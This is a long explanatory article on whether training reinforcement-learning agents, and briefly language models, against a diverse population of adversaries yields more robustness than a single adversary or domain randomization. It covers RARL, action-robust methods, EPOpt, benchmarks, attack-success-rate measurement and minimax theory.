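# Whether training against many diverse adversaries gives robustness that a single adversary cannot

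## Adversaries, robustness and diversity: what is being asked

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine learning system harder to break. An adversary, which can be a second learning system or a search procedure, looks for situations in which the system fails, and the system then trains on those situations. Researchers have applied the method to simulated robots, game-playing programs, image classifiers and language models. For language models, it overlaps with automated red-teaming, in which an attacker model writes prompts meant to make another model misbehave. Developers can then train the target model on the prompts that succeed.

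A system trained against one adversary may learn to beat that adversary and little else. The obvious remedy is to train it against several adversaries that differ from one another. It is hard to tell whether this gives protection that a single adversary cannot, partly because "robust" and "diverse" can each mean several things, and partly because adding adversaries usually changes the amount of compute used.

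### The learner and the adversary

A simulated robot can learn to walk through reinforcement learning. At any moment the robot is in some state, which is the positions and speeds of its parts, and it takes an action, which is how hard it drives each joint. The rule that picks the action is its policy. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number the designers define to measure how well it is doing, such as how far forward it has moved. An episode is one run, from the starting position until the robot falls or time runs out. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters over many episodes to increase the total reward per episode.

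The robot in this example is the learner, the system meant to become robust. Papers also call it the agent, protagonist, victim or defender. The adversary is often a second policy with its own parameters. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) let the adversary push on chosen points of the robot's body, such as a walker's feet, and rewarded it only for the learner's failure. The same terms apply to other systems. For an image classifier, an episode is a single picture, and the disturbance may be a small change to its pixels. For a language model, an episode is a conversation, and the adversary writes the user's side.

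Designers have to limit the adversary to a set of permitted disturbances. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) classifies disturbances by what they alter. With a self-driving car, for example, an adversary might falsify the sensor readings, add a few degrees to the steering angle the car has chosen, move the surrounding vehicles, or change how those vehicles behave. In a simulator, it can have what Pinto and colleagues call "super-powers", such as changing the friction of the ground while a robot is in mid-stride.

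The limits also cap the size of each disturbance. A cap of zero gives ordinary training, because the adversary can do nothing. If the cap is too high, the adversary can always stop the learner from completing the task, and the learner has nothing to learn from.

Together these pieces make a game with one winner and one loser, and its goal fits on one line. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, a study of simulated robots, write it for a single adversary that adds its own action to the learner's. In simpler notation it reads:

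$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi}\;h(\theta,\phi),\qquad h(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here θ are the learner's parameters, φ are the adversary's, and *h* is the learner's expected reward against that adversary. The rewards at successive steps are *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The adversary affects the rewards by changing what the robot does at each step.

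The sum in brackets is the total reward in one episode, and the 𝔼 in front of it averages that total over chance. For a given learner, the "min" picks the adversary that makes this average lowest. The "max" then picks the learner whose worst-case average is highest.

If a learner solved this minimax problem exactly, no adversary in the permitted set could push its expected reward below the minimax value. An exact solution takes too much computation for systems of this size, so researchers approximate one by co-training. Pinto and colleagues train the learner against a fixed adversary, then train the adversary against the fixed learner, and repeat.

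### Four tests of robustness

The cheapest test is the learner's score against a familiar adversary, one it trained against. A high score there is ambiguous, and the formula shows why. The "min" ranges over every permitted adversary, whereas training has produced only one of them, call it φ̂. In the same notation,

$$h(\theta,\hat{\phi})\;\ge\;\min_{\phi}\,h(\theta,\phi)$$

so the score against the familiar adversary can match the worst case or overstate it, never understate it. The score gives no clue to the size of the gap. An adversary that trained too briefly, or settled into a poor habit, yields the same pleasing number as a strong adversary facing a robust learner. Vinitsky and colleagues raise this problem when they explain how they chose their training settings, and they add the converse: a low score may only mean that the learner is bad.

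The learner has also adapted to the adversary it trained against. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that testing with the training attack probably overestimates robustness. Even if that attack was the strongest known, it may no longer be the strongest against a system tuned to resist it.

A held-out adversary, which typically comes from another training run and plays no part in this learner's training, avoids that second problem. The test takes little extra work because both policies already exist, and it will expose a learner that has merely memorised the adversary it trained against. But the held-out adversary was trained against a different learner, so it may miss faults specific to this one. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to such unadapted attacks necessary but far from sufficient.

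Researchers can also change the test conditions, in degree or in type, in ways the adversary could never have produced. In *Taming the Adversary* (2026), a paper on robot control, one set of tests applied forces of 4 and 6 to learners whose adversaries could push with at most 2.5. Vinitsky and colleagues change the type of disturbance. They train with adversaries that disturb the robot's actions, then test with changes to its mass and the friction of its contacts. Similarly, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) test image classifiers on types of attack that the classifiers did not see in training.

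A test with an adversary that keeps to the permitted set measures how well training solved the minimax problem, while a test under changed conditions measures whether the solution carries over to a different problem. Even a perfect solution is not guaranteed to carry over. Carlini and colleagues make this distinction using a threat model, a statement of the adversary's assumed goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that an attack from outside the threat model is informative but does not break the defence, because nobody claimed the defence would withstand it. For a robot about to leave the simulator, though, carrying over may be the main purpose of training. Pinto and colleagues used pushes to stand in for modelling errors, reasoning that unexpected friction acts like an extra force at the points of contact.

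The most demanding test is to freeze the finished learner and then train or search for a new adversary against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a frozen learner is part of the environment, so finding its weaknesses becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, similarly defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. If the designers then patch the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and someone has to build a new one.

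Game theory has a name for what this test estimates. The adversary that does the most damage to a fixed policy is its best response, and the policy's exploitability is how much a best-responding adversary can gain against it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, that is

$$\delta(\pi)=v^{*}-v(\pi,\,b(\pi))$$

where *v*\* is what the player would get if both sides played perfectly and *v*(π, *b*(π)) is what policy π gets against its best response *b*(π). Standard definitions average this over the players. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the reason for preferring exploitability to results against fixed opponents: such results can reward a brittle program that has learned the opponents' quirks.

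In small games researchers can compute the best response exactly. Elsewhere they must rely on whatever adversary their search finds, so a failed attack shows only that this method found nothing on this budget. Researchers should therefore report the budget with the result. Timbers and colleagues also treat the budget itself as a measurement. They observe that a chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, but takes far more training to beat.

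### Counting successful attacks

Tests of language models seldom have a running reward to report. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which the attack achieves its goal. That "or" hides a good deal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name suggests a share of attacks, while published rates generally give the share of goals that the attacker reached, and papers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability

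$$1-(1-p)^{K}$$

If *p* is 1% and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, the number allowed in one published comparison, is 98%. The attack success rate reported for the same model and prompts could therefore be 1% or 98%, depending on the number of tries.

A judge, often another language model, also has to decide which attacks succeeded. Suppose half the attacks on each of two systems truly succeed. If the judge catches 90% of the successes on one system and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, the measured success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the successes on the other system and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, the measured rate is 46%, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. A claim that varied attackers made a model safer therefore needs the same unit, the same number of tries and a judge with the same rates of both kinds of error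 on both sides of the comparison.

### What "many diverse adversaries" can mean

The weakest form of diversity is a difference in random seed, which fixes the arbitrary numbers from which training starts. Adversaries that share a design and a goal but have different seeds may or may not learn different behavior. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, built their populations of game opponents this way.

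Different behaviour is a stronger requirement, because the adversaries must make the learner fail in recognisably different ways, such as one catching a foot and another twisting the torso. Adversaries with different names or descriptions may not meet it. Carlini and colleagues mention two well-known attacks on image classifiers that are nearly identical except for a random first step, so running both adds little to running one. The task also limits how many different behaviours are possible. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents a learner needs depends more on how many high-level strategies a game offers than on how many states it has.

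Adversaries can also have different goals. In robot control they usually share the goal of making the learner fail, but AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a large league of agents with diverse objectives. With chatbots, one attacker model might try to extract private data while another tries to get instructions for something dangerous.

Finally, the adversaries may cause different kinds of disturbance, with one falsifying observations and another altering actions. Unlike the other senses of diversity, this one enlarges the set of permitted disturbances, and a learner may improve for that reason alone. Such a gain would not show that several adversaries search a given set better than one does, since a designer could give all the same powers to a single adversary.

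A test of diversity also has to separate its effect from those of the number of adversaries, their strength and the total compute, which tend to vary with it. Strength depends on both the limit on the disturbance and how close the adversary comes to the worst it could do within that limit. Adding adversaries can look like adding strength, because the best of ten adversaries with random starts is likely to be stronger than a typical one.

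Compute is the hardest of these to hold constant. Vinitsky and colleagues fix the total amount of simulated experience, so each extra adversary leaves less training for the others. Czempin and Gleave train every opponent for as long as the learner, so with *n* opponents the total training is *n* + 1 times the learner's own, or 81 times for a population of 80. A large population may therefore do badly under the fixed total because its members are undertrained, or do well under the growing total because of the extra compute. A fair comparison would give a single adversary the same total budget as the 80, and a fair test of diversity would compare the 80 with 80 near-copies of one adversary.

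### Two readings of the claim

The claim that a single adversary cannot give the same robustness as a varied population has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that no single adversary could, however well designed or long trained, while the weak version covers only single adversaries as researchers usually build and train them. Vinitsky and colleagues make the weak claim, limiting it to "standard parametrizations of the adversary", meaning the usual ways of turning a network's output into an action. They close by asking whether a population's benefits would disappear if a single adversary could play a mixed strategy, drawing one of several strategies at random for each episode.

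The weak and strong readings call for different evidence. Comparing a population with an ordinary single adversary tests only the weak reading. A single adversary that matched the population would refute the strong reading, but repeated failures to match it could not prove that reading, because there is always another design to try. Proving it would require an argument about what any single adversary can and cannot represent, which would depend on what counts as single. For example, a network that picks among ten stored behaviours at the start of each episode is one adversary if we count networks but ten if we count behaviours.

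An engineer with a fixed budget and existing tools needs only the weak reading to justify using a population of adversaries. The strong reading matters when deciding whether a better single adversary is worth building.

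## One learned adversary and domain randomization

Researchers who test populations of adversaries compare them with a single learned adversary and with domain randomization, two simpler methods. Domain randomization needs no adversary. The designer lists physical quantities that may differ outside the simulator, such as friction and mass, and the simulator draws new values for them in each episode. Using a population is worth the extra resources only if it beats good versions of both methods, and the published versions vary a lot in quality.

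### An adversary that pushes the robot

Pinto and colleagues designed Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) for policies that work in a simulator but fail on a real machine with a slightly different weight or grip. Nobody can list every such difference in advance, so they used an adversary's pushes to represent them.

The experiments used five standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in this field. The scores below are the average rewards of the best policy from each method, tested without any disturbance.

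| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Best score, no adversary in training | Best score, RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole balanced on a cart) | centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three links in a fluid) | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (a single leg) | foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2D (a two-legged walker) | both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

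Each round of co-training begins with the learner's phase. Both policies act in a batch of episodes, and at every step the simulator applies the learner's joint torques and the adversary's pushes together. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can move a policy, then adjusts the learner. In the adversary's phase, TRPO adjusts the adversary in the same way, using new episodes. Pinto and colleagues ran 100 rounds for the pendulum and 500 for the other tasks.

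The adversary has to keep learning, because otherwise the learner could adapt to one fixed pattern of pushes. The adversary's learned strategy made sense to human observers. When the cart stood still and the pole had begun to tilt, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go faster to stay underneath. A push the other way would have done less harm, since the cart could have slowed down.

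Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method, from different random starts. On the four harder tasks, RARL had the higher average reward even with no disturbance at test time. Its advantage was smaller among the best policies, where it was 7% to 8% better on two tasks and marginally worse on two others. On Hopper, at least, the adversary seems to have helped bad runs more than good ones.

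"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) also froze the finished policies and trained new adversaries against them. The RARL policies performed better against these adversaries than policies trained without any adversary, and they earned more reward under most combinations of changed mass and friction. This comparison shows only that training against one adversary is better than training against none. RARL also used more simulation, because the adversary trains on separate episodes.

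### An adversary that alters the learner's actions

RARL leaves the designer to decide where on the body the adversary may push. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoided that choice by giving the adversary the same controls as the learner. If the learner chooses action *a* and the adversary chooses *ā*, the robot carries out a blend of the two:

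$$a_{\text{executed}}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

The number α sets the adversary's strength. With α = 0.1, a learner's command of 0.5 and an adversary's command of −1 combine to give 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. Vinitsky and colleagues use a close variant that adds α*ā* to the learner's action without first shrinking that action.

Tessler and colleagues also studied a takeover version, in which the adversary's action replaces the learner's with probability α. They compare the takeover to a sudden shove and the blend to a steady force, such as the drag of a heavier body.

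With takeovers, some deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) is as good as any other policy. For blending, Tessler and colleagues prove that in some problems every deterministic policy does worse than the best randomized one. They still trained deterministic networks for both versions, and they acknowledge that for blending this searches too small a set of policies.

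In practice, slight changes in settings could also radically alter the blended version's results. On Hopper, they tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, four ratios of learner updates to adversary updates, and three ways of adding exploration noise, then tested the policies on body masses absent from training. The takeover version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse on either side, while the blended version showed no clear pattern.

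With settings chosen on Hopper, both versions beat ordinary training on most other tasks, often even without any disturbance. On the pendulum, however, the takeover version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suspected that the settings did not suit the task or that the adversary was too strong.

In a further experiment, Tessler and colleagues let the learner gather experience without interference but kept the adversary in the calculation that updates the policy. The blended version kept most of its improvement, which came from a more cautious update rule. Experiencing the attacks added only a little stability. The takeover version needed both the attacks during training and the adversary in the update. A gain after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that the learner has encountered particular attacks and learned to handle them.

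### Keeping a single adversary in check

A more recent implementation of RARL shows how much adjustment the method can need. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a library of robust learning methods and a common set of tests for them. On the walking and running tasks, they limited RARL's pushes to 5 newtons and gave both sides equal numbers of updates. On a maze and a car-racing task, they restricted the adversary by giving the learner two blocks of updates for each of the adversary's, or five in one case. The adversary also applied no force with a probability of 0.25 or 0.5 and had a warm-up period of 40,000 to 300,000 steps.

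Each of those settings bounds the adversary, and each has to be tuned. *Taming the Adversary* uses a ratio of cost to disturbance. Robust control engineers have long used such ratios to look for controllers whose errors stay within a fixed multiple of the disturbance. By this measure, a small push that topples the robot counts for more than an enormous push that does the same, so an adversary gains little by simply pushing harder.

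A curriculum raises the difficulty gradually, so that the learner has some competence before it faces the hardest conditions. The warm-up period in RobustRLlib is a simple example. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) goes further by reserving adversarial training for a later fine-tuning stage.

Stackelberg training makes one side a leader, which commits to a strategy, and the other a follower, which responds to it. Ordinary co-training updates each side as if the other will not change. A learner trained as the leader instead accounts for how the adversary will respond to each update. This order matches deployment, where engineers fix the policy before any disturbance arrives.

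All of these repairs keep one adversary. If they work, the trouble with RARL was at least partly poor optimization, meaning that a good solution existed and training failed to find it. A toy game shows how that can happen. Let the learner choose a number θ and the adversary a number φ, and let the learner's reward be θφ. The solution is for both to choose zero, because any other choice gives the opponent something to exploit. Suppose they start at θ = 1 and φ = 0, and each repeatedly takes a small step, a tenth of the slope, in the direction that currently helps it:

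$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+0.1\,\phi,\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi-0.1\,\theta$$

If they move at the same time, they spiral outwards and after 100 steps are about 64% further from the solution than when they began. If they take turns, they circle the solution indefinitely. A better way of taking steps would fix this without a second adversary.

A different problem arises with blended actions, where Tessler and colleagues proved that the best deterministic policy falls short however well training goes, because the solution requires randomness. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a similar limitation in the adversary. The usual network cannot represent a choice among several distinct strategies, however carefully it is updated.

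It is seldom clear which problem caused a published failure. The best clue comes from a test in which Tessler and colleagues reversed the update ratio, so that the adversary received several updates for each of the learner's. The learner got worse, although in theory the takeover version should reach the same result with either ratio. Tessler and colleagues suggest two possible causes, both related to optimization. The learner may have had too few updates of its own, or a faster adversary may have led both sides to settle early on a poor solution.

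Populations may also help with optimization. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) warn in *RRLS* (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite), a benchmark, that gradient methods can stop at a point where both players' gradients are zero but the game is not solved. They list populations among the ways to avoid such points. A population could therefore beat a single adversary in an experiment even where one well-trained adversary would have been enough.

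### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization avoids this contest altogether. Let ξ stand for a list of physical settings, such as friction, mass and motor strength, and let *P* be the distribution from which the simulator draws them. With *h*(θ, ξ) as the learner's expected reward under those settings, the goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[h(\theta,\xi)\right]$$

Domain randomization replaces the adversary's "min" with an average. In the most common form, the designer gives each setting a lower and an upper limit, and the simulator draws a value uniformly between them at the start of each episode. The sampling does not depend on the learner, so training is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a noisier environment.

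*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the hope that the real world will look to the policy like one more variation. Several groups have moved policies from simulation to reality this way. Vinitsky and colleagues mention a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target and a quadcopter flight policy. The arm was trained with varying friction, masses, table height and controller settings, and the flight policy needed no further training after simulation.

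OpenAI's researchers used the method to train a robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their earlier randomized training had carried over to a real robot, but only after much manual tuning. For the cube they used automatic domain randomization, which gradually widens the ranges during training. They hypothesized that once the environments are too varied for a network to memorize a solution for each, a policy with some memory will learn to adjust to its surroundings while it runs. For example, such a policy could work out the level of friction in the first few seconds and adapt to it, rather than use one compromise for every level.

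This method is simple, but the designer has to choose the right quantities to randomize and the right ranges for them. Mehta and colleagues point to evidence that the training needed grows exponentially with the number of randomized settings. They add that it is hard to tell why a transfer failed, so engineers adjust the ranges by trial and error. Pinto and colleagues had these difficulties in mind when they chose to apply forces instead.

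### Average and worst case

A policy can also have a high average score and still fail completely in some environments. Suppose policy A scores 100 in nine environments and 0 in the tenth, while policy B scores 80 in all ten. If the environments are equally likely, A averages 90, so domain randomization would select A over B. An engineer whose robot must never fall over would choose B, because it scores 80 in its worst tenth of environments and A scores 0.

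An intermediate criterion is the average over the worst five environments, where A scores (0 + 4 × 100)/5 = 80, the same as B. B scores higher when the average covers fewer than half of the environments, and A scores higher when it covers more.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) made this share an adjustable number in *EPOpt*. They call it ε and maximize the average reward over the worst ε of cases:

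$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[h(\theta,\xi)\;\middle|\;h(\theta,\xi)\le q_{\varepsilon}\right]$$

Here *q*ε is the score that a share ε of environments fall at or below. The objective is ordinary domain randomization when ε = 1 and approaches the worst case as ε shrinks towards zero. Statisticians and financiers call this objective conditional value at risk.

In each iteration, the algorithm draws 240 sets of physical settings and runs one episode with each. It ranks the episodes by total reward and updates the policy only on the worst fraction ε. With ε = 0.1, it learns from 24 of the 240 episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe this as a form of adversarial training, although the only adversary is the ranking step, which can select the hardest settings already drawn but cannot generate harder ones.

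In one experiment they trained Hopper policies on a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9. Each toppled when the mass at test time was even slightly different. A policy trained with ε = 0.1 on masses spread around 6 did well across nearly the whole range. They then varied four quantities at once and compared values of ε on a grid of test conditions:

| ε | Mean reward | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
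|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3133 | 1516 | 1005 |
| 0.5 | 3122 | 1196 | 984 |
| 0.2 | 3097 | 1833 | 1527 |
| 0.1 | 3063 | 2848 | 1618 |
| 0.05 | 2889 | 2633 | 1662 |

Lowering ε from 0.75 to 0.1 reduced the mean by about 2% and nearly doubled the 10th percentile, a far better trade-off than the one between A and B. Halving ε again, to 0.05, lowered both figures and barely changed the 5th percentile, so beyond some point extra pessimism only hurt performance.

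Training was also unstable when Rajeswaran and colleagues used small values of ε from the start, because updates based only on bad episodes teach the policy what to avoid but give it little to imitate. So they used ε = 1 for the first 100 of 200 iterations before switching to the smaller value, which amounts to a curriculum.

The policy also withstood some changes it had not trained on. When trained with torso mass fixed at 6 and only the other three quantities varying, it still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass varied too.

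Pinto and colleagues present RARL as another way to pursue the same objective, with the limit on the adversary's force in the role of ε. A stronger adversary pushes the learner into rarer and worse episodes. A learned adversary can seek out bad episodes, whereas EPOpt has to sample them by chance, but training the adversary and learner together is unstable.

Mehta and colleagues instead used a learned sampler to choose the training environments. They began with LunarLander, a small game in which the policy must land a spacecraft gently, and varied only the power of the main engine, from 8 to 20. Weaker engines make the task harder. A policy trained only on the range from 8 to 11 did better across the full range than one trained uniformly on all of it, so most of the uniform training had gone to easy settings.

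Nobody usually knows in advance which settings are hard, so Active Domain Randomization searches for them:

1. Several small sampling policies propose physical settings. The update rule pushes these policies apart, so that their proposals differ.
2. The learner runs once under the proposed settings and once in a standard reference environment.
3. A separate network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the learner's movements which environment it was in.
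4. The samplers earn more when the discriminator recognizes the altered environment, and the learner trains on the altered runs.

As the learner masters a difficult region, its movements there come to resemble its normal ones, so the samplers earn little reward there and move to other regions. In LunarLander, sampling stayed roughly uniform for 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the learner had mastered them, and then shifted to weak ones. Because the samplers are rewarded for making the learner behave differently, whether or not it fails, they would also favour settings that call for an unusual but successful manoeuvre.

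The method also helped outside the training range. Mehta and colleagues trained an arm to push a puck on mostly easy surfaces, then tested it on more slippery ones. Active sampling beat uniform sampling in all but one test region and varied less between runs. The uniformly trained policy at first learned some good behaviour for the hardest case but later lost it. Mehta and colleagues also report more consistent results on real robot arms.

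This version of domain randomization is already close to a population of adversaries because it deliberately keeps its several samplers different from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. The main differences are that their adversaries disturb the learner's actions directly and are rewarded for its losses.

### Benchmarks

Comparisons within a single paper tend to favour the method it introduces, so shared benchmarks are useful, although Schott and colleagues consider the benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning still young. Zouitine and colleagues trained five methods, all based on the TD3 learning algorithm, on five MuJoCo robots for five million steps each, with ten random seeds. In each test they varied three physical quantities over wide ranges. For Hopper, these were ground friction, from 0.1 to 3, and the masses of the torso and thigh.

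One of the five, M2TD3, is a single-adversary method whose adversary chooses the physical quantities themselves. The algorithm's estimate of future reward takes those quantities as an input, so it can learn how each one affects the robot. Zouitine and colleagues scaled the scores so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1:

| Method | Worst environment | Average over environments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 0 | 0 |
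| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Adversary blended into actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

Domain randomization and M2TD3 differ roughly as policies A and B do. Domain randomization has the better average reward and M2TD3 has the better worst case, as their objectives would suggest. RARL did worse than domain randomization on both measures. If it had only been overcautious, it would have had a lower average but a better worst case than domain randomization.

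However, the scores varied so widely between seeds that the worst-case gap is too small to be reliable. Randomization scored higher on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and RARL scored higher on the other two robots. (The paper's text reverses this ordering, but its scores are clear.) RARL also learned slowly on Walker and stabilized only near the end of training, which again suggests optimization trouble.

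M2TD3 is the most relevant method to the question of how many adversaries are needed, because it has only one and had the best worst-case score on four of the five robots. A poor result for RARL therefore cannot show that one adversary is too few. M2TD3 differs from RARL both in what the adversary controls and in how the learner trains, so we cannot tell from the benchmark which difference helped. M2TD3 and domain randomization also had the advantage of training on the same quantities that the test varied, such as the robot's mass, which the blended-action adversary could not change.

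Chen and colleagues ran broader tests, with 17 robust methods and 273 test conditions. In the main comparison, robust methods as a group beat standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. A score of 100 usually marks expert or near-expert performance. Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomization did best when the physics changed or the robot's responses lagged. On the walking and running tasks, it trained with variations of only 10% either way, while the tests went up to 40%.

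ATLA-SA trains a policy against a single adversary that falsifies the policy's observations. It also penalizes the policy for reacting sharply to small changes in what it observes, and gives it a memory. The method ranked first against disturbed observations and against disturbed actions, which it had not trained on. But when several kinds of disturbance were combined, its score fell below half of its undisturbed level.

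These rankings don't isolate the effect of the robust method, because the entries also differed in learning algorithm and training length. The leading version of domain randomization used the SAC learning algorithm, while both versions of RARL used others. ATLA-SA trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for RARL and one million for domain randomization. Chen and colleagues say that the gains reflect the strength of the underlying algorithm as well as the robust method. Neither benchmark includes a population of learned adversaries.

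Their robot-arm experiment is better controlled because the methods share one underlying algorithm and have matched amounts of training. The arm had to open a drawer under conditions outside the training ranges. Domain randomization matched the best method's 99.6% success rate but exceeded the permitted budget for strain on the arm's joints in every episode. The ordinary reward did not include that budget, and varying the friction and masses did not make up for the omission. A method that combined randomization with an explicit penalty for uncertain safety outcomes stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes.

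## Why several adversaries might succeed where one fails

The case for training against a population of adversaries starts from theory. Vinitsky and colleagues draw it from research on multi-player games. Laid out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The best attack on a learner that can adapt may be a mixed strategy, which picks one of several ways of attacking at random for each episode.
2. The usual single adversary cannot represent a mixed strategy.
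3. A population of adversaries can.
4. A learner trained against the mixture becomes hard to exploit.

The first step depends on the learner being able to adapt. Against a frozen learner, some fixed attack strategy always does at least as much damage as any mixture, because the mixture's damage is an average and can't exceed that of its most damaging strategy. Mixing helps the adversary only when the learner could otherwise predict the attack and prepare for it.

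### Pure and mixed equilibria

A pure strategy is one fixed way of playing, such as a learner with parameters θ or an adversary with parameters φ. A pair (θ\*, φ\*) is a pure equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone:

$$h(\theta,\phi^*)\;\le\;h(\theta^*,\phi^*)\;\le\;h(\theta^*,\phi)\qquad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and }\phi$$

Now let the learner draw θ from a distribution *p* and the adversary draw φ from a distribution *q*. A mixed equilibrium is a pair of distributions that satisfies the same inequalities on average.

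Many games have no pure equilibrium. In those games it matters who commits first, because whoever moves second can take advantage of what the other has chosen. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that mixing removes this advantage. If two players have opposite interests and each has a finite number of pure strategies, then

$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(\theta,\phi)\right]=\min_{q}\max_{p}\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(\theta,\phi)\right]$$

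Neural networks have infinitely many parameter settings, so they need a more general theorem. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) relies on a 1952 result by Irving Glicksberg, which guarantees a mixed equilibrium when the payoff is continuous and the parameters stay within closed, bounded ranges.

A pure equilibrium needs stronger conditions. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, use Sion's 1958 theorem. The theorem requires closed, bounded sets of strategies that contain every point between any two members. A blend of two learner strategies must earn at least the average of their rewards, and the matching condition must hold for the adversary. Network parameters generally don't meet the condition on blends, because averaging the parameters of two good walking policies seldom gives a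 good one.

Some games have a pure equilibrium, including the takeover game of Tessler and colleagues, because only one side acts at each step and neither has to guess what the other is doing at that moment. Their blended version may not have one. If the argument for populations is right, populations of adversaries should help more against blended disturbances, the kind Vinitsky and colleagues use, than against takeovers.

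### A robot in the wind

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the argument with a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. Some invented rewards make it possible to check each step:

| Robot's strategy | North wind | South wind | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brace | 7 | 7 | 7 |

This game has no pure equilibrium. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot does best to lean north. The adversary then does best to make the wind come from the south, and against that wind the robot does best to lean south.

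Suppose the robot trains against a single adversary that always sends a north wind. It learns to lean north, which earns 10 in training but 0 when the wind changes. Against an even mix of north and south winds, leaning either way averages 5 and bracing earns 7, so the robot learns to brace, which earns 7 whichever way the wind blows.

The mix does not have to be exactly even. If a share *s* of the adversaries are northerly, leaning north earns 10*s* on average, so bracing is better when *s* is below 70%. With two northerly adversaries out of three, leaning north averages 6.67, so the robot still braces. With three out of four, leaning north averages 7.5, so the robot leans and its worst case falls back to 0.

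Five adversaries that all push a robot in the same direction are no better than one. Extra copies can do harm when training draws every adversary equally often. A robot trained against one northerly and one southerly adversary learns to brace, but it learns to lean if two more northerly ones are added.

Now suppose the wind can also come from the east, and that bracing then earns only 2. The worst case for a robot trained on north and south winds falls from 7 to 2, and training against more north and south winds would not reveal the problem. An adversary that used an east wind would reveal it, but the robot could improve only if it had another stance that worked better.

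### A single adversary that mixes

The second step of the argument depends on how the adversary's network produces its actions. If the network is deterministic, the learner can prepare for its pushes. The usual alternative is a Gaussian policy, where the network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve and draws a new push from that curve at every step. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a narrow curve is nearly as predictable as a fixed push, while the pushes from a wide curve tend to cancel out.

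Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the robot gets a push of strength 1 at each step. A steady wind delivers a total push of 100 in one direction. An adversary that picks north or south at random at each step typically delivers a net push of only about 10, so the robot learns little about steady winds.

A single adversary can produce the same episodes as two adversaries if it picks a direction at random at the start of each episode and keeps to it. Half of its episodes then have a steady north wind and half a steady south wind. A designer can build such an adversary by giving the network a random number as an extra input at the start of each episode. An adversary with memory could do this without the extra input by pushing in a random direction on the first step and then continuing in that direction.

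Gidel and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, one network with a random input can closely approximate an equal mixture of *K* smaller networks. The single network needs only about as many parameters as the *K* smaller networks combined.

Gidel and colleagues also trained such networks on a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their troops among battlefields to win as many as possible. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so a good player has to mix several divisions. With three battlefields, a single network for each player learned to avoid both even splits and all-in bets on one battlefield. The networks also became harder to beat when they searched for the best response to them. The game is small, but the result shows that ordinary gradient training can find a useful mixture in a single network.

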